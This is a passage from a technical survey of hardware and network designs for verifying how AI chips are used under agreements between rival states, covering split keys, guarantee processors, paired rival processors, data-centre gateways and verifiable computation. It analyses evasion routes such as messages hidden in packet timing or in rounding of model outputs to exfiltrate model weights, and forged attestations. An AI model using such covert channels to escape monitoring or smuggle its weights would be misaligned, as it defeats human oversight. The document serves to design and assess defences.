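| Chips needed to use the key | Bad chips that could steal the key | Chance of enough bad chips to steal it | Bad chips that could stop the device | Chance of enough bad chips to stop it |
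|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 0.1% | 1 | 27% |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |

Mavroudis and colleagues chose secrecy because a chip that stops working is easier to notice and replace than one that quietly leaks secrets. This makes sense for a bank that owns the device but is more awkward for an agreement between rival states, because if each state supplied a chip, each could shut down the other's data centre.

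Spare groups don't solve this problem, because the prototype's groups all contain the same mix of manufacturers and a bad supplier would have a chip in every one. They do help when chips wear out, since one group can pass a key on to another. Each chip in the old group splits its share into pieces and sends one to each chip in the new group. Each new chip then adds up the pieces it receives to get its own share. Copying whole shares across would be simpler but unsafe, because bad chips in the two groups could pool different shares and rebuild the key.

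### What Myst still takes on trust

Myst depends on an operator to buy the chips from different suppliers, decide which ones work together, and set them up. It also depends on a developer to write and sign the software that runs on them. The guarantee no longer holds if that software is wrong on every chip or if the cryptographic settings are wrong.

Mavroudis and colleagues suggest that either the factories or a trusted offline facility could load the software and settings. If the factories did it, an adversary would have to compromise all of them to extract the secrets. An offline facility would have to load the right code, but it would have no secrets to leak, because the chips create their shares later.

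This improves on ordinary provisioning because inspectors from both sides can read a program and watch someone load it onto a card, whereas they can't confirm that nobody has ever copied a key. But they still depend on at least one card running the program it was given.

The larger problem for AI policy is that Myst requires trusting the operator, who is often the main suspect. A dishonest operator could buy every chip from a manufacturer it was colluding with. It could also simulate all the chips in software and present the result as a joint key, with signatures that would look the same. Dufka and colleagues state a similar assumption for their own scheme, that the central computer did not leave out or simulate any participants. They suggest checking this by contacting the participants through a separate channel.

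The verifier could take over part of the operator's job by choosing at least one chip, attending the key generation and recording the joint public key. If two rival states each brought a chip they trusted, neither could sign without the other's chip, and neither would have to trust the other's manufacturer to protect the key. Each would still have to leave its chip in a place the other might control. Myst's smart cards strongly resist tampering, but a state would be a much more capable attacker than most.

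Protecting a key doesn't prevent it from being used to sign a false statement. Myst's chips sign whatever an authorised host sends them, and Mavroudis and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised host could obtain bogus signatures, though not the key itself. In an AI server, the measurement of the software would still come from the AI chip. If that chip misreported the software, three honest smart cards would still sign the report. Splitting the attestation key therefore doesn't remove the need to trust the AI chip's manufacturer, unless the other chips check what they sign.

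Myst may be better suited to keys that people use rarely and deliberately. Mavroudis and colleagues suggest dividing a software-signing key among developers' laptops, managers' computers and securely stored chips. A manufacturer's certificate authority could work similarly, with several states or companies each holding a share of the key that endorses new chips. The manufacturer then couldn't endorse a false chip alone, provided the other holders checked each request. This would need no changes to the AI chip, but it wouldn't stop the manufacturer from copying the device secrets of genuine chips.

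### Signal's key recovery

The messaging app Signal has used key splitting on a much larger scale. People who lose their phones need a way to recover the key to their encrypted backups, and Signal doesn't want to be able to read those backups itself. Connell, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System*, describe its solution, SVR3. It divides the secret among protected areas of processors, known as enclaves, in three places:

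- Intel's SGX in Microsoft's cloud
- AMD's SEV-SNP in Google's cloud
- Amazon's Nitro in Amazon's own cloud

The user recovers the secret with a PIN. Because PINs are easy to guess, the enclaves delete their data after a fixed number of guesses. An attacker who controls two of the three enclave types and their clouds still cannot exceed that limit. The servers cost $0.0025 per user per year, and recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds. By July 2024 Signal had rolled out an initial version to millions of users and was still deploying the full system.

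SVR3 protects a secret that the user's phone holds in full before backup and again after recovery, whereas a Myst key never exists in one place. SVR3 also doesn't sign anything, but it divides the operator's role among three cloud companies, so no single company has physical access to all the hardware.

Splitting the secret still requires trust in manufacturers' endorsements, because the phone checks an attestation from each enclave before it sends anything. Each share's safety depends on the honesty of the hardware's manufacturer, but one safe share out of three is enough to protect the secret. Users also depend on Signal for the app on their phones, although anyone can read the app's code.

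Connell and colleagues base their confidence on how quickly companies patch flaws, since an attacker would have to break all three systems before anyone noticed and replaced the vulnerable ones. This argument is good when the flaws are accidental but weaker for collusion, because a manufacturer that planted a backdoor could keep it secret for years while its partners obtained the other two shares.

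Researchers have proposed more general systems of the same kind. *TeeDAO* (2026), for instance, would manage a committee of different enclave types for long-running confidential services.

### Three chips and one firmware

Some bitcoin wallets also use chips from several manufacturers. A wallet protects a seed, a random value from which it derives the owner's keys. According to Coldcard, a wallet brand of Canada's Coinkite, its Q and Mk4 models contain security chips from Microchip and Maxim and a main processor from STMicroelectronics. An attacker has to compromise all three to extract the stored seed. Coinkite's *Donjon Faults SE2 on Mk4* reports that Ledger, a competitor, broke into the Maxim chip with a laser in its laboratory but did not get the seed. In 2026 Ledger's laboratory also broke one of the chips in the Trezor Safe 7, a rival wallet. According to Crypto India Magazine's *Trezor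 and Tropic Square Disclose TROPIC01 Chip Vulnerability in Safe 7 Wallet*, the companies said the wallet's other layers kept users' funds safe.

Dividing the storage did not protect the seed from a mistake in how the wallet created it. Coinkite's *Understanding The COLDCARD Mk4 Security Model and Secure Element Use* had told customers that random number generators in all three chips contributed to the seed. But a firmware error from March 2021, which came to light in July 2026, had made Coldcards use a predictable software generator instead of the main processor's hardware one. The Hacker News' *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) explains that the factory settings had switched off an option for the hardware generator, and a software library checked only whether the option existed, not whether it was on.

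A seed of this type should have 128 bits of randomness. Coinkite estimated that seeds from the older Mk3 had about 40 bits and those from the models with three chips about 72. Fortune (2026) reported that thieves could guess seeds on their own computers without touching a wallet. On 30 July an attacker emptied 1,196 bitcoin addresses in 41 minutes, taking about $70 million. Nobody has publicly reconstructed a victim's seed and matched it to one of those addresses, so the link between the flaw and any particular theft remains unproven.

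The three chips had different makers, but one company's firmware controlled how they worked together. Myst is safer in one respect, because each chip draws its own share and one good random number is enough. But all its chips run the same program, so a mistake in it could also affect every share. As a partial remedy, Dufka and colleagues built a program that lets chips running different signing methods sign jointly, so the chips need not share the same code.

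Owners can also require signatures from several wallets to spend their bitcoin, but this helped only if the wallets weren't all affected. In the forum post *Towards New Self-Custody Best Practices*, Seed Cat (2026) writes that some people lost this benefit by using two Coldcards, and recommends wallets from different vendors. Seed Cat also warns that four rival brands rely on the same cryptographic library, and suggests choosing wallets that don't share such code. The post also recommends that owners draw the random words for the seed themselves, so that they don't have to trust a chip to generate them. Coinkite said that the bug alone did not endanger seeds to which owners had added at least 50 fair and private dice rolls.

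## Requiring security chips from rival manufacturers to agree

Even honest security chips that share a key will sign a false report from a dishonest AI chip, because they receive only the report. To detect this, the security chips need direct access to the data entering and leaving the AI chip.

### Putting a security chip in the data path

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a short memo, uses the term "accelerator interlock" for an arrangement in which instructions must pass through a separate processor before the AI chip can load them. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), this separate processor, the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world, and a tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both.

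*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the interlock in more detail. All data and instructions would enter the AI chip through the interlock, so the guarantee processor could record or block them without relying on the AI chip's own reports. The guarantee processor would also encrypt outgoing data and exchange keys with its counterparts on other chips, which would let it identify which chips were working together. It would need this information because AI chips mostly multiply matrices, and one chip's work may look the same whether it belongs to a small job or an enormous training run.

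The guarantee processor could also check the AI chip's arithmetic. In one design, the operator's software declares each operation, and the guarantee processor repeats a random sample of the work to see whether the answers match. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it rechecked that share of operations at random, it would have about a 99.5% chance of checking at least one of 1,000 false declarations. This would show that the chip did the declared work, but a dishonest chip could do hidden work as well. The results of that hidden work would still have to leave through the interlock.

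The closer the interlock is to the AI chip, the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate the cost of encrypting three kinds of traffic on Nvidia's H100:

| Connection | Data rate | Share of the chip's computing power needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|
| Memory beside the processor | 3,000 GB per second | About 11% |
| NVLink, which joins nearby AI chips | 900 GB per second | About 3% |
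| PCIe, which leads to the wider network | 128 GB per second | About 0.5% |

They favour putting the interlock in the network card, which connects a server to other servers, because a third party could replace the card without redesigning the AI chip. But some data never reaches the network card. In Nvidia's NVL72 system, 72 AI chips exchange data over NVLink, so the intermediate results of a workload that fits in one of these systems could bypass the card. The card can also read the AI chip's memory, but those reads pass through other components and a sophisticated attacker might fake them, which the AI chip's manufacturer would be well placed to help with.

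A guarantee processor built into the AI chip would have better access to the data and be harder for an operator to tamper with, but the AI chip's manufacturer would then be making the processor meant to check its own chip. A guarantee processor from an independent manufacturer has to be a separate piece of silicon, even if it shares a package with the AI chip.

### Two processors built to one specification

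An interlock reduces how much the verifier has to trust the AI chip's manufacturer, but it requires trust in whoever made the guarantee processor. A dishonest maker could build one that approves forbidden work. Such a processor could also compromise its neighbours. In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne describe, each processor encrypts the data it sends with a single key and gives that key to every recipient. A dishonest recipient could use the key to read the sender's other transmissions or impersonate the sender.

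Aarne and Petrie propose a design for states that can't agree on one trusted processor. Two rival blocs would each design and manufacture a guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A backdoor in one processor would then be of little use unless the other had a matching one. The proposal leaves the technical details open, but a device might work as follows:

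1. The interlock gives both processors the same data.
2. Each processor applies the agreed rules and produces an output, such as permission to run a program or a record of a finished workload.
3. A small circuit, the comparator, checks whether the outputs are identical.
4. If they are, the comparator releases the output. If they aren't, it locks the device.

The processors would need to use the same random numbers, because even honest processors would produce different outputs if each drew its own. They could create the numbers together, committing to their contributions before revealing them, as Myst's chips do when they create a key.

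A comparator could block a backdoor in encryption. AES-GCM, a common method that Petrie and Aarne consider for the interlock, needs a new nonce for every message, and reusing one can reveal the key. A dishonest processor working alone could reuse a nonce to leak its key to an eavesdropper. If it were paired with an honest processor, which would use the correct nonce, their encrypted outputs would differ and the device would lock.

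Attestations need slightly different treatment because the processors have different device secrets, so their signatures will never match. Each processor would have to sign its own copy of the report, and the verifier could compare the copies. A device used only for attestation might therefore not need a comparator. A device would need one to stop forbidden work as it happened, or to prevent either processor from sending out confidential data.

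Even identical outputs could contain a hidden message in their timing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway at the edge of a data centre to remove such signals. The gateway uses passive optical splitters and generates random numbers through joint coin flips, so the two sides don't need a processor that both trust.

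Countries outside the two blocs could use the paired processors without trusting either manufacturer, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding. Believing that of rivals is easier than trusting a single supplier, although two leading AI powers might share an interest in spying on other countries or restricting their chips. Aarne and Petrie expect the design to work best with two blocs, each made up of countries that trust one another. A country that distrusts the leader of its own bloc is in much the same position as an outsider.

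To illustrate the cost, they suggest that a second set of components might raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the AI chip's price. That would add $1,500 to the price of a $30,000 H100, or $6 billion for 4 million chips. Petrie and Aarne guess that extra costs become a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, at 5% if regulations require the spending, and at 20% if it has high-level support. An overhead of 10% would therefore be hard to justify commercially, but states that regard AI as a major security threat might accept it.

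### Enclosures from rival blocs

An operator who could rewire the comparator could make it release any output. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an enclosure around it that both blocs trust. It could be several nested enclosures, with each bloc designing and producing its own. A bloc that knew a secret way into its own enclosure would still have to get through its rival's.

Nested enclosures protect the comparator from the operator but not from the company that made it. However, a comparator can be simple enough to make with an older process that is easier to inspect.

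The enclosures may be the weaker part. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best ones available today. Enclosures for AI chips also have to let out heat, up to 1,200 watts from a single Nvidia B200, and every added layer makes this harder. Repairs would be awkward too, since both blocs would want to be present whenever someone opened a device. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 AI chips, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. Putting spare chips in each enclosure would reduce the need to open it.

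Aarne and Petrie also suggest a version without nesting, in which each bloc makes the enclosures for the other bloc's chips. Each would want to make strong enclosures to stop its rival from tampering. Bloc A could leave a secret weakness in the enclosures it made, but would gain little if bloc B kept it away from the chips inside.

The same exchange would not work for guarantee processors, because a manufacturer may be able to exploit a flaw in one remotely. A guarantee processor receives licences and software updates from outside. If bloc A made the processors for bloc B's chips, it could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and later use that flaw to restrict the chips.

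Some enclosures would carry a similar risk. Petrie and Aarne describe designs that respond to tampering by destroying the AI chip with a voltage surge or a material that burns at high temperature. Bloc A could add a hidden trigger to such an enclosure and use it to destroy bloc B's chips. Enclosures that only show evidence of tampering are safer to exchange, and Petrie and Aarne consider them sufficient for verifying how someone has used a chip.

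### How many makers have to approve

If a device locks whenever its two processors disagree, either processor's maker can shut it down, as with a split key that needs every chip. A maker could build a processor that gives a wrong answer on a certain date or after receiving a certain message. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that using several manufacturers may increase the risk of sabotage by one bad processor. An accidental fault would also lock the device, and the comparator couldn't identify the faulty processor.

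With three processors from different makers, the device could take a vote. Suppose it needs approvals from *m* of *n* processors. Then *m* colluding makers can approve anything they like. To block a legitimate request, colluders have to leave fewer than *m* honest processors, which takes *n* − *m* + 1 of them. For three makers, the options are:

| Approvals needed | Colluders needed for a false approval | Colluders needed to block the device | What one dishonest maker can do alone |
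|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 3 | Approve forbidden work |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 3 of 3 | 3 | 1 | Shut the device down |

The number of colluding makers needed for false approval and the number needed for shutdown always add up to *n* + 1. Raising *m* by one therefore means that false approval takes one more colluder and shutdown takes one fewer. Only adding makers can make both harder. To withstand either attack by *t* colluding makers, a device needs chips from at least 2*t* + 1 makers, which means three makers if one is dishonest and five if two are.

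Requiring two of three processors to agree seems the best rule for three makers, but its safety depends heavily on who makes the third processor. If that company secretly answers to bloc A, then bloc A controls two votes and can both approve forbidden work over bloc B's objection and shut down bloc B's chips. Bloc B would be safer with two processors that must both agree, because bloc A could still shut down the chips but could not approve anything alone.

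States would face the same choice when updating the rules applied by guarantee processors. Petrie and Aarne describe a processor that accepts new firmware once it has valid signatures from enough authorised parties. An update could change who may sign the next one and how many signatures it needs, so colluders who reached the required number once could permanently exclude everyone else from signing updates. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for some updates than for others, and changes to the signing rules should be among those that need the most.

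Under Aarne and Petrie's basic plan, all the major states or blocs would have to sign each new version, which might expire after three months. Devices without a valid version would lock. A state that had found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller number of signatories extend the current version.

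That smaller number is also hard to choose. If one signature were enough, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension needed two signatures out of three, two states could threaten to withhold theirs unless the third met their demands. Aarne and Petrie write that when an update needs *k* of *n* votes to pass, *n* − *k* votes can block it, but the correct number is *n* − *k* + 1.

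A shutdown would do less damage if expired devices still allowed a limited amount of computing. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset and expect it to be very difficult to include in early devices. If someone found a security flaw in it, the other states couldn't make operators install a fix.

These signatures cannot replace the vote among processors, because a processor with a backdoor could ignore the signature check. But states could avoid much of the shutdown problem by using the devices only for verification. A disagreement between processors would then lead to an investigation, while the AI chips kept running. Aarne and Petrie also think such agreements would probably be more stable, because a state that caught its rival cheating could respond immediately with its own unrestricted chips.

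### Trust divided between the chip maker and the platform

Google has built a system that divides trust without duplicating chips. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage et al., 2024) describes how it analyses data from people's phones inside protected areas of AMD processors. A program called the ledger holds the keys to the data. Before uploading data, the phone checks the ledger's attestation and a policy that lists which programs may process the data and how often. The ledger releases keys only to those programs.

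The system divides trust between the hardware manufacturer and the rest of the platform, which includes the software's developers and the data centre's operators. Eichner and colleagues argue that users' privacy is safe as long as either one is sound. If the hardware works as promised, its attestations identify the software. Google publishes the relevant code and records approved programs in a public log run by an independent non-profit, so outsiders can look for programs that break the privacy rules. If the hardware has a weakness, someone on the platform side still has to exploit it.

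Requiring security chips from rival manufacturers to agree is cheaper than adding a rival's processor, and it also protects against a manufacturer acting alone. It does not protect against the manufacturer colluding with the data centre's operator, which is how the hospital in the earlier example lost its records. In an agreement between states, the manufacturer and the operator may answer to the same government. Paired guarantee processors would be better in that case because the second manufacturer would belong to the rival bloc.

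An operator might not need the manufacturer's help to defeat the protections. Eichner and colleagues say that the first version does not resist physical attacks, side channels (such as clues from timing or memory use) or vulnerabilities in the processor. If one of these attacks succeeds, users depend on the operator's honesty. The public log doesn't help with a hardware backdoor either, because it records only software.

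Phones could also apply an approval rule like the ones above to software, accepting a program only if several parties, perhaps including an independent auditor, have endorsed it. As of March 2025, Google's production system did not require this, and Eichner and colleagues list it as future work.

### What exists so far

The parts of these designs are at very different stages:

| Part | Stage described |
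|---|---|
| Google's system for processing phone data | In production |
| Network cards with programmable processors and fast encryption | On sale, but mostly with proprietary designs |
| Strong enclosures for small cryptographic devices | On sale from IBM and Private Machines, but not adapted to AI chips |
| Guarantee processor that measures an AI chip's power use | Prototype |
| Interlock that checks workloads automatically | Research plan |
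| Gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues | Architecture and a rough cost for a demonstration device |
| Rival guarantee processors, comparator and nested enclosures | Proposal without a detailed design |

The power-measuring prototype takes readings from outside the AI chip and does not control the chip's data, so it provides little evidence about whether an interlock would work. The 2024 memo's goal was to have convincing prototypes of the wider flexHEG design by the end of 2025, and it excluded supply chain security from its scope.

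Petrie and Aarne outline a research programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Designing an open guarantee processor would take 10 to 40 person-years. If it proved easy to fit to existing AI hardware, deployment could begin within two to four years. If the AI chips' designers had to build it in, the new chips would take roughly four to eight years to replace older ones in the most advanced AI work. The programme's four projects cover the enclosure, the guarantee processor, the recording of workloads and the automatic checks. None would produce a comparator or a second processor from a rival manufacturer, so these estimates leave out the work of getting two independently designed processors to agree on every output.

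## Checking AI chips from outside instead of trusting their makers

A guarantee processor has to sit beside the AI chip it checks, so rival states must first agree who will design, make and install it. Some researchers would instead check only what goes into and comes out of the AI system. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recommends putting much less effort into complex chips that two rival states could both trust. Cankaya points out that nuclear arms-control researchers pursued shared electronics for three decades and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

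The draft assumes that the operator's government and all its domestic companies may be working together to break the agreement, and that the verifier's government and companies may be working together to steal the operator's secrets. Each side therefore distrusts every processor that it did not make and assemble at home, even after inspecting it. But the draft also assumes that both sides want to avoid getting caught, so random checks can deter them.

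### What passes through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues describe a gateway for the link between a data centre and the outside world. It gives the verifier a hash of everything that passes through, while the operator keeps the data itself. Data travels through a network in packets, each with contents and a header that contains addresses and other handling information. An AI model's answer would leave the data centre like this:

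1. The AI server sends the answer to the gateway, which sits just inside the equipment that encrypts traffic for the internet. The gateway therefore handles unencrypted text.
2. A device called an active warden overwrites the header fields in which the server could hide a message. It fills padding with zeros and puts random numbers in fields that have to be unpredictable.
3. The warden holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that the gaps between them can't carry a message either.
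4. The verifier's hash processor hashes the contents of an agreed number of packets.
5. The hash travels to the verifier on a separate fibre. On the way, a device belonging to the operator resends it on a new schedule, which removes any message hidden in its timing.

Requests from users take the same route in reverse.

Passive optical splitters let each side watch the other's equipment. A simple splitter has no circuits, only fused glass fibres that split light from one fibre into two. A splitter on the hash line gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier's processor sends. The operator has the same traffic, so it can calculate the hashes itself and would notice anything extra. Another splitter lets the verifier's processor confirm that the operator's device passed on its hashes unchanged.

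The warden's random numbers need similar care because anyone who chose them could use them to send messages. Each side commits to a number before revealing it, as Myst's chips do when they create a key, and the gateway combines the two. Both sides then know which values should appear in the headers and check the warden's output through splitters. The design therefore needs no processor that both sides trust, which avoids the supply-chain problems that Ilhan and colleagues surveyed.

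### Checking the records later

A hash doesn't show whether the work behind it was permitted. The verifier has to choose some hashes and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, not to the verifier. Machines there hash the data again and rerun the AI model on the recorded inputs. If the results match, the verifier has good evidence that the data centre did that work.

The operator has to keep careful records for this. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token (a word or part of a word), and two answers contain 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, so the operator needs both answers to reproduce it. Hashing larger groups helps protect the operator's secrets. If each hash covered one token and nothing else unpredictable, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find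 the one that matches.

If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The formula is the same as for sampling chips, but checking a record doesn't destroy anything. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. A single false record among billions would still almost certainly go undetected.

The AI model's answers are the biggest remaining gap. AI chips round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A checker that tolerates these differences lets the operator influence a few word choices and hide a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. In a data centre with 200,000 AI chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that makes 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three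 days. This is a worst case in which every chip works at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. An operator who faked hardware failures instead could send only about 1 kilobit a day and would need over 17 million years to send the same model.

Exact replays would close most of this gap. The MIRI overview proposes that the operator record the chip model, the software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and how many requests it processed together. Cankaya has used such information to simulate the rounding of a 4-billion-parameter model in software, but the program is a proof of concept that is not built for speed.

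Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits a second, roughly 2,500 times slower than a typical data-centre link. The separate parts look more practical. Other researchers have built a warden that handles 100 gigabits a second. A programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash about 410 gigabits a second with 13% of its circuitry, more than the roughly 320 gigabits a second that a data centre with 100,000 AI chips would send out. Even with very wasteful record-keeping, the hard drives to store a year of that traffic would cost about €22.5 million, under 1% of the cost of the data centre. The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

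### Recomputing on three kinds of machine

The machines that rerun the work also need checking, because they handle the operator's secrets and determine whether the operator has cheated. The MIRI overview proposes at least three, with different hardware, software and supply chains. The operator would trust one, the verifier another and a third party the last. They would sit inside the operator's data centre, cut off from other networks, and receive identical data. They would release a verdict only if they all agreed.

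| Step | What it catches |
|---|---|
| Ask for the data behind a random hash | Records that the operator has lost, altered or made up |
| Rerun the work | False claims about the model, inputs or settings |
| Screen the work with agreed software | Banned uses, unapproved models and undeclared training |
| Compare the machines' verdicts | A faulty or dishonest machine |
| Watch the building and its cables | Hidden connections and people tampering with equipment |
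| Fill a server's memory with random data and ask for samples at short notice (optional) | Memory that the operator has set aside for hidden work |

The trusted machines don't have to be powerful, because each side could use a small trusted computer to control an ordinary AI chip that it doesn't trust. The computer gives the chip the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed result, so a chip with a backdoor can't just copy it. The computer then compares the chip's result with the claimed one. But the operator supplies the settings for the replay, so a colluding manufacturer might build a chip that reads the wanted result from a message hidden in those settings. Using chips from several makers would expose this unless all of them were colluding.

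Requiring unanimity protects the operator, because the verifier's machine can't send out a secret disguised as a verdict. It also lets the operator's machine block a guilty verdict by disagreeing. A disagreement starts an investigation without locking any AI chips. Investigators would still have to distinguish cheating from a fault, and the overview doesn't include a procedure for this. Each deliberate fault could also reveal one bit to the verifier, so the two sides would need to agree on how many faults to tolerate.

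All of this depends on physical monitoring, because a hidden cable or radio would let the operator bypass the gateway. The overview relies on guards, cameras, radio and sound sensors, power-line filters, and jamming to keep hidden signals below kilobits per second, since blocking them completely is much harder. At 1 kilobit per second, sending out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. The room with the checking machines may contain only three server racks, but it needs stricter protection because even a few bits could matter there.

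### A slow chip that checks a fast one

A small trusted chip can also check a large untrusted one without repeating its work. *Verifiable ASICs* (2016), by Wahby, Howald and colleagues, considers a customer who trusts an old domestic factory but needs a fast ASIC, a chip designed for a particular task, from an advanced foreign one. The customer could buy the same chip from two foreign factories and compare the outputs, but this check could fail if the factories colluded. The researchers consider that a distinct possibility because so few advanced factories exist. In their system, Zebra, the fast chip must give a slow chip from the trusted factory a proof that each answer is correct.

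The calculation has to consist of layers of additions and multiplications. The slow chip starts with the outputs and works back, using random numbers that the fast chip can't predict. Suppose the correct outputs are 3 and 6, but the fast chip reports 3 and 5. The slow chip treats its two reported numbers as points on a line:

```
reported line = 3 + 2q
correct line  = 3 + 3q
```

The reported line meets the correct one only at q = 0, so if the slow chip picks q at random from about 2⁶¹ numbers, the reported line will almost certainly give the wrong value. The fast chip must then justify that value using the previous layer, which it can do only by making another false claim. The slow chip continues layer by layer until it reaches the inputs, which it knows, and detects the false claim there. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations each, the method misses a wrong answer less than once in 10¹⁵ attempts.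 The guarantee holds however the fast chip behaves, so it covers every Trojan that changes an answer.

A calculation with d layers of G operations takes about d × G steps. Checking it takes about d × log G, plus the time needed to read the inputs and outputs. Producing the proof gives the fast chip far more work, so Wahby and colleagues compared the resources both chips use together with what the slow chip would need to do the calculation alone. They used simulations and cost models, with a 350-nanometre trusted chip and a 7-nanometre untrusted one. Zebra did two to three times better than the slow chip alone on large versions of a calculation common in signal processing, and about twice as well on several hundred cryptographic calculations at once. It did better only when more than a decade separated the two manufacturing technologies and the calculation involved tens of thousands of operations.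 Even then, it used orders of magnitude more resources than trusting the fast chip without checking its work.

Zebra also left out the work of preparing and delivering the fresh secret data that the slow chip needs for each check. The data arrives on a hard drive, and at 10,000 calculations a second, a 10-terabyte drive lasts about a day. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing*, a 2017 follow-up by Wahby, Ji and colleagues, calls this a "preposterous assumption about daily delivery of hard drives". Their new system, Giraffe, saves energy even when this preparation is counted, once it runs about 30 copies of a calculation in parallel. It handles calculations 500 times larger than Zebra's, up to about 100 million operations, but needs a similarly large technology gap.

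AI models are much larger still. A model with 13 billion parameters performs roughly 26 billion operations per token. Newer software can prove such a calculation without specialised chips. The MIRI overview cites zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's calculation for 2,048 tokens. The calculation itself would take that chip roughly a second, so proving every answer would be impractical, but proving a sample might be feasible. One A100 could produce 300 such proofs in under three days, enough for a 95% chance of catching an operator who misreported 1% of its records.

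Zero-knowledge proofs keep the model and the customers' data hidden from the verifier. The verifier could check the proofs on its own computer at home, which would make the three machines in the operator's data centre unnecessary. But existing proofs use whole-number arithmetic, and nobody has yet combined them efficiently with an exact simulation of an AI chip's rounding.

### A trusted base under untrusted dies

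*2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that puts the trusted part underneath the untrusted ones. Many processors now consist of several dies mounted on a silicon base called an interposer. If the interposer contains logic as well as wires, it can check messages between the dies. The interposer can use an older 65- or 90-nanometre process, so a trusted domestic factory could make it even if foreign companies made the dies.

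Each message has to pass through the interposer, which attaches the sender's identity, so a die can't send messages under another die's identity. A monitor then checks each request to read or write memory against a list of permissions and blocks any request the list doesn't allow. It can also stop a die from copying a known secret, such as a key, into shared memory.

A second kind of monitor checks the messages that keep the dies' temporary copies of data consistent. These messages normally bypass memory permissions, so a Trojan could use them to claim another die's data, make the other dies discard their copies, and write false data into main memory. The monitor stops the system when a die sends such a message about memory it isn't permitted to use. It also hides other dies' messages from a die that might be eavesdropping.

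Williams and colleagues, reviewing their own earlier designs, report an average slowdown of about 4% on a 64-core processor. That test used ordinary programs, and AI accelerators move far more data. The monitors check only who uses which memory, so a bad die could still return wrong answers or misuse memory it has permission to read. Secure boot is still future work, so the design doesn't yet let a remote verifier confirm which software sets the permissions.

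### Where the trust goes

| Design | Whose honesty matters less | What still has to be sound |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | The AI chips' makers and the other side | Splitters, each side's own processors, and the guard on the building |
| Three checking machines | The AI chips' makers | Each side's own small computer, and the room |
| Zebra and Giraffe | The fast chip's fabricator | The designer, the slow chip's fabricator and whoever joins the chips |
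| Interposer | The dies' makers, for memory access | The interposer's maker, the firm that mounts the dies, and the permissions |

The gateway and the checking machines require the least trust in manufacturers. Each side has to trust its own manufacturers, but not its rival's, which is much easier for a state with a chip industry than for one without. That trust could still be misplaced. If the operator's partners had planted a Trojan in the verifier's hash processor, the processor could hash an innocent record in place of the real traffic. The MIRI overview therefore proposes building the network taps from several devices with separate supply chains and comparing their hashes. Cankaya and colleagues add that programmable chips are harder to sabotage in advance, because their manufacturer doesn't know which circuit the buyer will load.

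Splitters are a good choice for the remaining parts that both sides must trust, because both sides can examine them under a microscope or swap one out and take it to a laboratory. But a splitter only copies light, so each side also needs a receiver to turn the light into data, and fast receivers contain complex signal-processing chips. The overview acknowledges that securing the supply chain for such chips takes years, even if only one side has to trust them.

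Zebra and the interposer still require trust in a factory, but not the one that makes the AI chips. This helps a state that uses foreign chips in its own data centres and has an older chip factory at home. It helps less in an agreement between rivals, because each state's domestic factory is foreign to the other. Zebra's slow chip would also have to sit in the rival's data centre, where the rival could tamper with it. The interposer is at least easier to inspect, because it is made with an older process.

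### Uses that outside checks don't cover

None of these designs would have protected the hospital's records from its cloud provider. In the gateway system, the operator keeps all the data unencrypted because it has to produce the data when the verifier asks. Zebra proves that an answer is correct but hides nothing from whoever runs the chips. Zero-knowledge proofs hide data from the verifier, but the operator still needs the data to make the proof. A customer who wants privacy from the operator still depends on the root of trust inside the chip.

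The gateway also can't locate a smuggled chip or enforce a licence. It covers only data centres whose operators have agreed to install one, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for undeclared chips to other methods. Because the checks happen after the work has run, they can expose forbidden work but can't prevent it.

Training is harder to monitor than answering users' requests because the chips exchange enormous amounts of data with each other, and little of it has to leave the data centre. The MIRI overview proposes either drawing the monitored boundary around the whole training cluster or tapping the much faster links inside it, probably by sampling the light they carry. Engineers are still testing whether passive splitters work reliably at those speeds.

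## Would a manufacturer collude, and would anyone find out?

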